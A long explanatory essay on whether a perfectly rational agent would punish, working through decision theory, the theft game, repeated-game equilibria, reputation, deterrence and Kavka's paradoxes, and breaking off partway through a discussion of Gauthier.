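# Would a perfectly rational agent punish? Punishment, emotion and rational choice

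## The question and the terms it depends on

The question is whether an agent that always picks the best means to its goals would ever accept a loss in order to harm someone who has done wrong. It arises in moral philosophy, decision theory and game theory. Punishment comes after the wrong and does not undo it, so a punisher who gains nothing from it only adds a second loss to the first. People punish all the same, and states spend heavily on courts and prisons. Anger moves people to punish even where they stand to gain nothing, and it is not obvious whether that makes anger a defect or an asset in a decision-maker.

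### Rational agents

A rational agent, in the sense standard in decision theory, picks, given its beliefs, the option with the highest expected value by its own goals, whatever those goals are. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, works through the case of someone wondering whether to spend a year living on a boat. She puts the chance that the boat is seaworthy at one half. The year is worth 200 to her if it is and 20 if it is not, while staying at home is worth 100 either way. The boat's expected value is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so she should go. In general, for an action A and possible states of the world S₁ to Sₘ,

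EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ),

where p is the agent's probability for a state and u the value she sets on the outcome of A in that state.

The values come from the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. It allows strange goals as such but requires preferences to be consistent. An agent who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay to trade A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up with A again and less money. The view goes back to David Hume, who held, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, that reason cannot move anyone by itself and can only find the means to satisfy the passions. Many philosophers think this account is too minimal; Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, names Robert Nozick and David Schmidtz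 among them. Infinite values, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk also pose technical challenges to the expected-value rule, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) still describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality.

"Perfectly rational" therefore means less than it seems to, and many disputes about punishment arise from reading more into it. In particular, a perfectly rational agent need not be selfish. *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms* (Elster 2005) contrasts two research programmes that undermined the old picture of rational self-interest. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found people violating the standards of rationality, while the economist Ernst Fehr found them departing from self-interest. Someone who pays to hurt a cheat may be departing only from self-interest, and so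 be as rational as anyone else. An agent that cares enough about seeing wrongdoers suffer will give something up to punish them, which is consistent with decision theory. It is harder to say whether a perfectly rational agent without that preference would punish.

Being rational also doesn't require being calm. Thoma distinguishes using the theory as a standard for judging actions from using it as a procedure for choosing them. An action can meet the standard even if the agent calculated nothing, and people who are bad at estimating expected values may do better with a simple rule of thumb. A furious person can therefore meet the standard, and being calm does not guarantee meeting it.

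A rational agent need not be all-knowing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) imagine a man who crosses a street and is struck by a door that has fallen off an aircraft. Crossing was still rational, because rationality concerns expected success given what the agent has perceived. Likewise, whether a punishment was rational depends on what the punisher had reason to expect, not on whether it worked.

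### Punishment and its neighbours

Philosophers have mostly written about punishment by the state. H. L. A. Hart's classic definition, which drew on Antony Flew, has five elements: unpleasant consequences, an offence against legal rules, an actual or supposed offender, deliberate administration by someone other than the offender, and a legal authority to do it. *What is punishment?* (Thomsen 2022) gives counterexamples to most of these. In the counterexample about authority, a child who feels unfairly treated refuses to speak to a parent for a week. It sounds natural enough to say that the child is punishing the parent, though the child has no authority over the parent.

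A broad definition of punishment works best for questions about rational choice. Punishment is a harm that one party imposes on another because of what the other did, or what the punisher believes the other did. A court that convicts the wrong person on good evidence still punishes her. Punishment is called costly when the punisher also loses something by it, and third-party when the wrong did not harm the punisher. Many theorists would add that punishment must condemn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) uses this condition to separate punishments from penalties such as parking tickets, which may deter without expressing censure. The broad definition includes parking tickets, because a fine changes a driver's incentives whether or not anyone condemns him.

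Self-defence differs from punishment in that its purpose is to stop a harm that is coming or under way. It loses that purpose once the danger has passed, which is usually when punishment begins. Thomsen describes a borderline case in which the authorities have excellent grounds to expect a serious offence from a citizen. They prevent it, and they also imprison her for many years for the offence she would have committed. Thomsen does not find it odd to call that punishment. It is not punishment on the definition above, because nobody believes she has done anything yet, but the case shows that preventing an offence is distinct from sentencing someone for it, although the two tend to occur together in ordinary policing.

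Compensation gives value back to the victim, whereas punishment may give the victim nothing. A thief who returns the purse has settled a material debt, but retributive theorists who see punishment as repayment hold that the thief still owes the victim a moral debt.

Punishment is hardest to distinguish from the withdrawal of cooperation. Fehr counts ostracism as a form of punishment. Elster is more careful. He ties anger to an urge to punish and contempt to an urge to avoid, while granting that being shunned can cause horrible suffering. A useful test is whether the person would still withdraw if it didn't hurt the other party. A shopkeeper who stops giving credit to a customer who never pays is protecting himself from further losses. If he also refuses the customer's cash, losing money in order to hurt him, he is punishing him. Withdrawal and punishment are hard to separate in repeated dealings,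 because refusing to cooperate further is often the main sanction available.

### Means and desert

Instrumental punishment is punishment as a means to a later result. In criminal justice, the usual aims are to deter the offender or others from future wrongs, to incapacitate the offender (a prisoner cannot burgle houses), and to reform him so that he no longer wants to offend. Punishment can also signal a norm by showing everyone that the group treats the conduct as wrong and will act on it. Jeremy Bentham took the instrumental view when he wrote that "all punishment in itself is evil" and admissible only so far as it promises to exclude some greater evil. On this view, each punishment is justified only if its benefits outweigh its burdens and there is no less burdensome way of getting them.

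The aims also require different circumstances. Incapacitation works even in secret, while deterring other people and signalling a norm require an audience. Deterring or reforming the offender matters to a self-interested punisher only if the offender might harm her again.

Punishment is retributive when someone imposes it because the wrongdoer deserves it, regardless of the consequences. Positive retributivists hold that desert is itself a reason to punish, and in principle a sufficient one. Negative retributivists claim only that nobody should suffer more than they deserve. This limits punishment without recommending it, so it combines easily with instrumental aims. A reason to punish is retributive rather than instrumental if it would still hold when the punishment had no effects beyond the harm itself. Whether desert could motivate an agent that does not already care about it is a separate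 dispute. Spite is valuing another's loss for its own sake, whether or not they did wrong.

### Emotion

Theorists have no generally agreed definition of emotion, but they largely agree on what a typical episode contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She appraises the bear as dangerous, her heart rate and blood pressure rise, her face changes, and her attention narrows to the bear. She also has an urge to flee, and the experience feels unpleasant. The main theories differ over which part is essential. Some identify the emotion with the feeling, others with the evaluation or the motive.

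Anger fits the pattern closely. Aristotle defined it as a desire for revenge, accompanied by pain, in response to a real or imagined slight to oneself or someone close. This definition includes an appraisal, a feeling and an urge. Elster follows Descartes in using "anger" for the victim's emotion and "indignation" for the onlooker's. He argues that both emotions bring a tendency to punish, but that it is weaker in the onlooker.

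Because these parts can vary independently, each can be assessed separately. The appraisal may be mistaken because there was no slight. Even when the appraisal is accurate, the urge may serve the agent's goals or undermine them. One can also consider an emotion's effects on behaviour apart from the feeling. A functional emotion is an internal state that steers behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not it feels like anything.

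### The theft game

A small game shows why the question is difficult. A thief can take 4 units from a victim. If he does, the victim can then pay 1 unit to cost the thief 6. The two will never meet again, nobody is watching, and both know the rules. Measured from where they start, the outcomes are these:

| What happens | Thief | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft, no punishment | +4 | −4 |
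| Theft, then punishment | −2 | −5 |

*Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* describes the standard method for such a game, backward induction, which solves the last stage first and then works back to the beginning. At the last stage the victim has already lost 4, and punishing would take her to −5, so she does not punish if she cares only about her own units. The thief can work this out and steals, because stealing yields +4 and not stealing yields 0.

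In another pair of strategies, the victim plans to punish any theft, and the thief, expecting this, does not steal. Neither gains by changing plans alone, since the victim never has to carry out her plan. But a threat is credible only if its maker would have reason to carry it out when the time came, and the victim would have no reason to punish once she had been robbed. Game theorists exclude such cases by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by deviating at any point, including after someone has deviated. The only such equilibrium here is for the thief to steal and the victim not to punish.

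Now suppose the thief is unsure what the victim will do and puts the probability of punishment at p. Stealing gives him 4 for certain and costs him 6 with probability p, so he expects 4 − 6p. That is negative when p is greater than 2/3, and then he does not steal. (Making him hand back the 4 units would not do the same job. He would expect 4(1 − p), which is never below zero, so he would lose nothing by trying.)

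The victim thus has a strong interest in the thief believing she will punish, but no interest in punishing. Before the theft, she would pay up to 4 units for a device that made her punish without fail, because the thief would then leave her alone and the device would never have to operate. After the theft, she will not pay even 1 unit to punish. Such a device is a commitment, which is anything that fixes a later choice in advance so that others can count on it. MacIntosh (2022) describes situations in which an agent can gain only by being able to commit to an act that it would be to its disadvantage to perform. Much of the argument over whether rational agents punish concerns this gap between wanting others to expect punishment and wanting to punish, and whether a rational agent can close it.

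The victim would punish if she had different goals. Suppose she values each unit a thief loses at a fraction w of one of her own. Punishing him is then worth 6w to her and requires giving up 1 unit, so she does it whenever w exceeds 1/6, and a thief who knows this doesn't steal. This deters him only because she values the losses of thieves in particular. If she were spiteful and could give up a unit to hurt him whether or not he stole, he would lose the 6 units either way and might as well take the 4.

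### Three standard games

Three other games are standard in work on cooperation and punishment. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Albert W. Tucker named it in a lecture on John Nash's work, according to *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 2 units and the other player gains 3. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, the defector gains 3 and the cooperator loses 2. Each player does 2 units better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

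In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts the division or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. By backward induction, a responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. Rejection is effectively a costly punishment, since a responder who turns down 2 units out of 10 gives up 2 to deprive the proposer of 8. Elster lists two other games among those used in Fehr's experiments: the dictator game, in which the proposer imposes the division, and the trust game, in which one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to send back.

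The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. In one example, four players each have 10 units and choose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each unit contributed brings the group 2 units but returns only half a unit to the contributor. Some versions add a second stage, in which players see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. As Elster notes, rational and purely self-interested players would contribute nothing and punish nobody. As in the theft game, nobody would pay to punish in the second stage, so nobody has reason to fear punishment in the first. With more than two players, punishing a free rider benefits the whole group if he then contributes more, but only the punisher pays for it, so every player would rather leave it to someone else. Economists call this the second-order free-rider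 problem.

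## When punishment pays: repeated dealings and reputation

In the theft game the victim had no reason to punish, because the game ended there. She may have one if the two will meet again, since giving up 1 unit now can lower the chance of losing 4 units at each later meeting. How far that chance must fall to make punishment worthwhile depends on how much weight she gives to future payoffs. Game theorists express this weight as a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth relative to the same payoff now. It can reflect impatience, the risk that the two never meet again, or both.

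Suppose δ is 0.9 and one encounter remains. If punishing lowers the chance of another theft by d, the benefit to her is 0.9 × 4 × d = 3.6d, so punishing is worthwhile if the chance falls by at least about 28 percentage points. If encounters never end and the effect lasts, the later rounds together count for δ/(1 − δ) = 9 times as much as a single round now. The benefit is then 36d, and a fall of about 3 points is enough.

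This calculation assumes that punishment will reduce later thefts, but a rational thief will not stop stealing just because the last theft went badly. He needs a reason to expect the next one to go badly too. He has one if the victim follows a strategy that makes her later conduct depend on his, or if he has learned from the punishment what sort of person she is.

### Trigger strategies

Strategies that base a player's moves on the other's earlier conduct are usually studied in the prisoner's dilemma. Baumann and Baumann (2025), in *When Reciprocity is not Enough*, use a common set of payoffs: 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Equilibria of Infinitely Repeated Games*, define the two best-known strategies for the repeated version. A player using grim trigger starts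 by cooperating and defects forever once the other has defected. A player using tit-for-tat also starts by cooperating, but answers each defection with one defection in the next round and otherwise cooperates.

Against a grim-trigger player, cooperating for ever yields 3 a round, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting yields 5 at once and 1 a round afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when

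3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. The sanction is credible, because a player who expects permanent defection can do no better than defect. Modica (2025) proves the general point: if some set of actions is an equilibrium of the single round, then repeating it in every round, whatever has happened, is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game.

Tit-for-tat, which looks more sensible, is not subgame perfect, as Game Theory 101's *The Folk Theorem* notes. If the victim of a defection retaliates while the offender, also following tit-for-tat, returns to cooperating, the two then take turns defecting, and the victim gets 5, then 0, then 5 again. If she lets the defection pass, both get 3 a round from then on. With δ at 0.9, taking turns gives her a discounted average of about 2.6 a round, so she would rather forgive. She prefers to retaliate only if δ is below 2/3,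 where tit-for-tat no longer deters the initial defection.

### The folk theorem and the punisher's motive

Patient players can sustain many patterns besides steady cooperation. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold him when he responds as well as he can. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because someone whose opponent always defects can defect too. A combination of average payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces it, and individually rational if it gives every player more than his minimax value. According to the folk theorem, as Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, state it, any feasible and individually rational combination can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided that players discount the future little or not at all. (Game theorists knew the result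 for years before anyone published it, hence the name.)

A weaker version, which requires only that nobody can gain by changing plans alone, is easy to prove. If someone deviates, the others hold him to his minimax value forever. But Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that the others may not want to do this, since it can hurt them too, and that "it must also be in the interest of the punishers to punish."

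Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, had solved this problem for players who do not discount the future. In their solutions, players punish an offender until they have wiped out his gain. They do the same to anyone who fails to punish, to anyone who fails to punish that player, and so on without end. Fudenberg and Maskin show how the scheme can fail once players discount. In their example, the punisher loses 2 in every round she holds an offender at 0, so she suffers more than he does. She will punish him only if she would otherwise face a longer punishment than his, and he will carry out that threat only if he would otherwise face a longer one still. Each step requires more patience than the one before, and no discount factor below 1 is high enough for all of them. Lengthening a punishment can deter players who discount only so much, because the added rounds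 are so far off.

Their own solution for two players is simpler. After any deviation, both players keep each other's payoffs low for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original pattern. If either stops early, the count starts again. The punisher accepts the bad rounds because they are the only way back to the good ones.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that players who discount future payoffs can support any subgame-perfect path of play with one plan for normal times and one punishment plan for each player. A player's punishment starts whenever he deviates, whatever he did, and starts over if he resists it. Players don't need to "make the punishment fit the crime," as Abreu puts it, because the penalty that deters a large wrong also deters a small one. If everyone is rational and nobody slips, nobody ever suffers the penalty.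 Proportion matters to such players only when people make mistakes, since they must then impose the penalties.

With three or more players, there may be no set of actions that holds every player to their minimax payoff at once. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore reward the punishers. After the punishment ends, each punisher receives slightly more than they would have if they had been the offender. This works only if the group can raise the punishers' payoffs without raising the offender's by as much, which is impossible when all players always receive the same payoff. In a three-player example with identical payoffs, the minimax value is 0, but every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives each player at least 1/4 at any discount factor below 1.

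### Adding a costly sanction

A grim-trigger player punishes by withdrawing cooperation, and given what she expects the other player to do, defecting doesn't lower her payoff in that round. Costly punishment is harder to justify. Baumann and Baumann describe a single prisoner's dilemma followed by a second stage in which each player can give up 1 unit of payoff to reduce the other's by 10. If both plan to cooperate and to punish only a defector, neither can gain by changing only their own plan. But the threat is empty, as in the one-off theft game, because carrying it out after a defection would only lower the punisher's own payoff.

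Repetition can make such a threat credible. Take the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let each player, after seeing the other's choice, pay 1 to cost him 6 before the round ends. The players follow this pattern:

- Both cooperate.
- If one defects, the other punishes him at once, and both go back to cooperating.
- If the victim fails to punish, both defect for ever and nobody punishes again.

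A defector ends the round with 5 − 6 = −1 instead of 3, so he loses by defecting however impatient he is. Punishing lowers the victim's payoff by 1. If she doesn't punish, she gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Punishing is worth it when 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

So for discount factors between 1/3 and 1/2, the sanction makes steady cooperation possible. No other strategy could sustain it without the sanction, because permanent defection already holds a defector to his minimax value. The sanction helps because it takes effect at once, so the defector need not care about later rounds, as he must under grim trigger. Only the victim has to care about them, and she gains just 1 unit by not punishing.

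The repeated theft game has an equilibrium of the same kind. The thief does not steal, the victim would punish any theft, and if she ever let one pass he would steal in every round afterwards. By punishing, she gives up 1 unit and protects 4 units in each later round, so a victim who cares only about her own units would punish when δ is at least 1/5. Her reason to punish depends on what the thief would conclude if she didn't. In a different equilibrium, he steals whatever she does, and she has no reason to punish.

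### The chain-store paradox

These patterns depend on the players not knowing which round will be the last. If two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 50 times, they have no future cooperation to protect in round 50, so both defect. Their choices in round 49 then can't affect round 50, so they defect in round 49 too, and so on back to the first round.

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974) gives the best-known form of the problem. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each, and the competitors decide in turn whether to enter. If a competitor stays out, he earns 1 and the chain earns 5. If he enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them nothing. In the last town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it would share the market, and the competitor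 enters. The competitor before him can work this out and knows that the chain would gain nothing later by fighting him, so he enters too. By the same reasoning everyone enters, and the chain earns 2 × 20 = 40. If fighting the first entrant had kept out the other 19, it would have earned 95. Selten found it disturbing that this reasoning conflicts with plausible behaviour, and concluded that a theory of limited rationality is needed to explain what people do.

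Other economists kept the chain rational but made its competitors slightly unsure that it was. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small uncertainty about the players' payoffs to Selten's model. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, used the same idea to argue that predatory pricing can be rational. Sceptics had thought it too costly to the predator and too unlikely to drive out a rival.

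With Selten's numbers, a little uncertainty is enough to deter most of the competitors. Suppose they see a 1 per cent chance that the chain is a type that enjoys price wars and always fights. An ordinary chain that shares even once reveals that it is ordinary and faces entry in every later town. In the last town, a competitor stays out only if he thinks a fight is more likely than not. An ordinary chain won't fight there, so he must put the chance that the chain is the fighting type above 1/2. One town earlier, a chance above 1/4 is enough, because an ordinary chain would now fight some of the time to be taken for the fighting type. The threshold halves again with each earlier town. With seven towns to go it is 1/128, which is less than 1 per cent, so the competitors in the first 14 towns all stay out and the chain doesn't have to fight. In the last six, competitors start to enter, and an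 ordinary chain eventually shares the market.

So an ordinary profit-maximiser can gain by being ready to punish, because others cannot rule out that it enjoys punishing. But the result depends on which unusual type they suspect. Fudenberg and Maskin show that varying the irrational type's behaviour can produce approximately any outcome that endless repetition allows, however small the probability of that type. If competitors suspected some other quirk, a rational chain would have reason to imitate that instead.

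Reputation also works only if others take the trouble to learn it. Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, model a large population whose members meet at random. A challenger can try to take something valuable from a defender, who can yield or fight, and both lose something if they fight. The challenger can first pay a small fee to check the defender's record. If every defender would fight, checking wastes the fee, so challengers stop doing it. If nobody takes anything, defenders never have to fight, so their readiness to fight can fade unnoticed until challengers start taking things again.

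Strictly speaking, no single state of full deterrence in this model is stable, but deterrence can last if a check reveals only what the defender did last time. If challengers lose much less by checking than by fighting, most starting points lead to a population in which challengers leave property alone and a large share of defenders would fight for it. The challengers who check make fighting worthwhile before they die out. If challengers can instead see how often a defender fights over the long run, defenders settle on fighting just often enough to deter them, a share v/(v + c) of the time. Defenders then all look alike, so challengers no longer gain by checking, and deterrence collapses. The agents in the model respond only to the current state of the population, so its results bear more on how reputations evolve than on what a far-sighted agent would do.

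### Probability and severity

A state can vary both how often it catches offenders and how severely it punishes them. The economist Gary Becker analysed this choice in 1968. In his model, a rational offender weighs the gain from a crime against the penalty and the chance of incurring it. The state chooses the probability and severity that minimise the combined cost of crime, enforcement and punishment.

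In the theft game, a thief who would gain 4 from stealing and lose 6 if punished stops stealing once the chance of punishment exceeds 2/3. If he would lose 60, a chance just above 1/15 is enough. Catching thieves takes police and courts, while raising a fine takes little more than a change in the law, so the cheapest policy in the model tends to be a severe penalty that the state seldom imposes. If punishing costs the state 1 unit for every 6 the thief loses, the expected cost of punishing a theft at the threshold is 2/3 of a unit under either policy. The severe policy therefore saves money only on detection, though detection may account for most of the total cost.

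The argument has several limits. An offender cannot pay a fine larger than what he owns, and the harsher alternative is usually prison, which is expensive. If robbery already carries the maximum penalty, a robber has less reason to spare a witness. Wrongful convictions also do far more harm when penalties are severe.

Credibility is a further limit, because a harsher penalty can be a weaker threat when the punisher has to find it worthwhile each time. Becker set this aside by assuming that the state carries out its policy. At the theft game's rate, a victim immediately loses 10 units by inflicting a loss of 60. In the repeated game, where leaving a theft unpunished invites theft for ever, she would carry out that penalty only if δ were at least 5/7, compared with 1/5 for the milder penalty.

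### Punishing on behalf of a group

The severity of the second-order free-rider problem depends on the size of the group. In the four-player public goods game, where the experimenter doubles the pot, a player who withholds his 10 units costs each of the others 5 a round. Suppose one of them can pay 2 to reduce his payoff by 12, and this makes him contribute in every later round. If δ is 0.9, his later contributions are worth 5 × 9 = 45 to her, so she would punish him even if she were sure nobody else would. But the other two would each gain the same 45 without paying, so all three have reason to wait for someone else to act.

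In a larger group she has no reason to punish, even as a last resort. With 100 players and the same doubling, one person's missing contribution costs each of the others 0.2 a round, and restoring it is worth 1.8 to each of them. Nobody would pay 2 for that, although the 99 together would gain about 178.

One remedy is a rule that names a punisher for each offence and treats her failure to punish as another offence. She then compares losing 2 now with losing 12 in the next round, and she punishes if δ is at least 1/6. The same comparison holds for whoever must punish her if she fails, and for the next person after that. These punishments need not grow longer at each step, as they do in Fudenberg and Maskin's example, because the offender loses six times as much as the punisher. But the group must notice who failed to punish, which is often harder than noticing who failed to contribute.

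Groups can also punish offenders by excluding them from something enjoyable. Baumann and Baumann describe neighbours who look after a shared playground and invite only the volunteers to their barbecues. Free riders hate to miss the barbecues, but bigger barbecues are more fun, so the volunteers also enjoy themselves less when free riders are excluded. The threat is therefore not credible unless the neighbours have some further reason to carry it out.

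### A hundred prisoners at 99 degrees

A rule that punishes non-punishers can enforce almost any conduct, useful or not. Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata (2023), bases an argument against punishment on this in *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*. Patient players can already sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by refusing to cooperate with defectors. An option to harm one another lowers everyone's minimax value, which she argues makes more bad equilibria possible but no more good ones.

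Her illustration is a prison with 100 inmates, each of whom has a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in Celsius is the average of the dials, everyone wants it as low as possible, and nobody can die of the heat. They could all set their dials to 30, but they all choose 99. If anyone goes lower, everyone chooses 100 in the next round and then returns to 99. Anyone who sets a dial below 100 in a punishment round triggers another.

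The most that a prisoner can gain by disobeying comes from turning the dial all the way down to 30:

| | Temperature if he obeys | Temperature if he chooses 30 | Relief now | Extra heat next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal round | 99 | 98.31 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Punishment round | 100 | 99.3 | 0.70 | 1 |

He obeys in a normal round if the discount factor δ is at least 0.69, and in a punishment round if δ is at least 0.7. So if δ is at least 0.7, nobody gains by deviating at any point, and the pattern is subgame perfect. This needs a direct check because all the prisoners share one payoff, and the folk theorem can fail in such games when players discount future payoffs.

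*Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* retells the story with a punishment that lasts for ever, and that version is not subgame perfect. Once the permanent 100 degrees has begun, a prisoner faces no further penalty, so he is better off turning his dial down and lowering the temperature to 99.3. In the one-round version, he helps to punish because doing so ends the punishment.

In an equilibrium, nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy, but that doesn't explain how a group would get there. One reader of the retelling ran a small simulation in which agents mostly kept their current strategy and sometimes switched towards ones that had done better. All ten runs ended with everybody at 30. Because the runs began with randomly chosen strategies, they are better evidence about whether a group would drift into the bad equilibrium than about whether it could get out. Getting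 out would not take many people. Two prisoners who kept their dials at 30 would face at most 98.6 degrees even if the other 98 punished them in every round, which is already better than the 99 degrees of the bad equilibrium.

Taylor is right that the option to punish makes worse outcomes possible. In the prisoner's dilemma with the added sanction, an opponent who always defects and always punishes can hold a player to 1 − 6 = −5, whereas without the sanction the player could guarantee at least 1. Two patient players could therefore be stuck in an equilibrium that gives each an average of −4.

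The other half of her claim, that punishment adds no good equilibria, holds for the prisoner's dilemma if players are infinitely patient. It fails for players with discount factors between 1/3 and 1/2, who can sustain steady cooperation only with the sanction. It also fails in the repeated theft game, however patient the players are. A victim who cannot punish has no cooperation to withdraw, so the thief can count on 4 units in every round and has no reason to stop. With the sanction, an equilibrium without theft exists. The thief's gain in that game equals the victim's loss, so stopping the theft benefits only the victim. But most real thefts harm the victim more than they benefit the thief, so stopping them also raises the total payoff.

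### Renegotiation

If Taylor's prisoners could talk, they would presumably agree to turn down their dials. Talking could also undermine the equilibria that deter wrongdoing. After a defection, two grim-trigger players each face 1 a round for ever when they could both have 3, so both would gain by agreeing to forget the defection and start again. A player who foresees that agreement has no punishment to fear, so he defects. Game theorists call an equilibrium renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point at which all of them would prefer to switch to another part of the same plan. Grim trigger is not renegotiation-proof, because after a defection both players would prefer to return to cooperation.

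The costly sanction does too, since skipping it saves the victim 1 and the defector 6. The outcome depends on how they bargain. The defector would pay up to 6 to avoid the sanction, while the victim would drop it without any payment, because dropping it already saves her money. He pays nothing if he is the stronger bargainer, but if she is, he pays her nearly 6, and the prospect of that payment still deters defection.

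Players can avoid the problem with a punishment that benefits the victim. Suppose that after a defection, the offender must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperating. The victim gets 5 in that round instead of 3, so she won't agree to skip it unless the offender compensates her. He accepts a payoff of 0 if δ is at least 1/3, because refusing would restart the penance. But the prospect of penance deters him from defecting in the first place only if δ is at least 2/3. In this game, penance therefore requires more patience than grim trigger, which the victim would bargain away but which deters defection when δ is at least 1/2.

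An audience also makes a punisher less willing to make a deal. If the chain store calls off a price war in the third town because both sides would be better off, it shows the remaining 17 competitors that it is not the type that always fights.

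## Whether to carry out a threat that has failed

Suppose the theft game is again played only once, so that the victim has no later dealings or reputation to protect. If she makes no threat, he steals and she loses 4. If she intends to punish and he believes it, she loses nothing if he is deterred. If he steals anyway, she loses 4 from the theft and 1 from punishing him, or 5 in total. If the threat fails with probability q, she expects to lose 5q. This is less than 4 as long as q is below 0.8, so the intention would be worth having even if it failed three times out of four.

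A threat to punish a thief can fail because he doubts the person who made it, wants the goods more than she supposed, or acts without thinking. Whatever the reason, punishing him would now be a pure loss to her. A thief who foresees this won't believe her threat, which game theorists would call non-credible. To deter him, she must either remove her later choice about whether to punish or be someone who would punish even at a loss.

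### Taking the choice away

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that people can gain by visibly restricting their own later options. If a general burns the bridge behind his army, the enemy can see that the army can't retreat and must expect it to fight. Someone who doubts that he would carry out a threat himself can hand the decision to a person who would. Schelling's examples include using thugs and sadists to collect extortion money, and conspicuously giving authority to a military commander whose motives everyone knows. A machine that nobody can switch off can also make retaliation automatic.

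Any of these would work for the victim. She could appoint a delegate who pays the 1 unit cost of punishment himself, provided he values each unit the thief loses at more than a sixth of one of his own. If she has to pay, she must be unable to call him off, because after a theft she would want to save the money. The arrangement deters the thief only if he knows about it before he decides. The punishment also has to fall mainly on thieves. Suppose an automatic device also punishes a share e of the people who don't steal. A thief ends at −2 and someone who doesn't steal expects −6e, so stealing becomes the better choice once e exceeds 1/3.

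Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, summarises Schelling's results as showing that someone trying to deter another person may gain by having fewer options, lacking information or being irrational. Theorists of nuclear deterrence have often relied on irrationality without admitting it. Zagare (2023), in *Double Deterrence*, objects that the theory behind mutual assured destruction assumes that states are rational when being deterred but irrational when deterring others. A state that has already suffered an all-out attack may gain nothing by destroying the attacker, so a rational government would not retaliate, and a rational enemy would know that.

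A commitment device avoids this inconsistency because nobody has to choose retaliation after the attack. For the same reason, it shows only that a rational agent would arrange beforehand for punishment to happen, not that she would punish. Philosophers have argued mostly about an agent who has no such device and can only resolve to retaliate.

### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. The intention would very likely deter the attack. But if it failed, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and slow the world's recovery, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka draws three conclusions, which are mainly about morality, though much of the reasoning also applies to self-interest.

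He argues first that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Most intentions matter only because they lead to actions. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the intended action never happens. Someone can therefore want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out.

He next concludes that a rational and morally good agent can't form the intention to retaliate. She can pledge to retaliate, but a rational intention requires a disposition to act that comes from her view of the reasons, and she thinks the reasons are against retaliating. A vengeful person, who wants to punish serious wrongs however much it harms others, can form the intention. So some people can perform right actions that a rational and good person cannot.

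The good agent's remaining option is to corrupt herself, which Kavka thinks could be the right thing to do. She might start a process of re-education that she expects to make her willing to retaliate. Kavka compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. Her altered future self would then play the role of Schelling's delegate. She can bluff in the meantime, and keep bluffing if the process fails.

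The victim in the theft game is in a similar position, except that the obstacle is self-interest rather than morality. She would gain by intending to punish, but she can't rationally intend it while she sees that punishing would be a pure loss. Kavka later isolated this difficulty in his toxin puzzle (1983), which involves neither an enemy nor a moral question. A wealthy scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes that you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He is very good at detecting intentions, and once midnight has passed, the money is yours whether you drink or not. You know at midnight that you will have no reason to drink in the morning, so it is hard to see how you could intend to do it.

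### Gauthier's reversal

David Gauthier argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that if it is rational to form the intention to carry out a threat, and nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, then carrying out the threat must be rational too. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, points out that this looks like a fallacy, because punishing doesn't become rational just because it would be convenient for the victim if it were.

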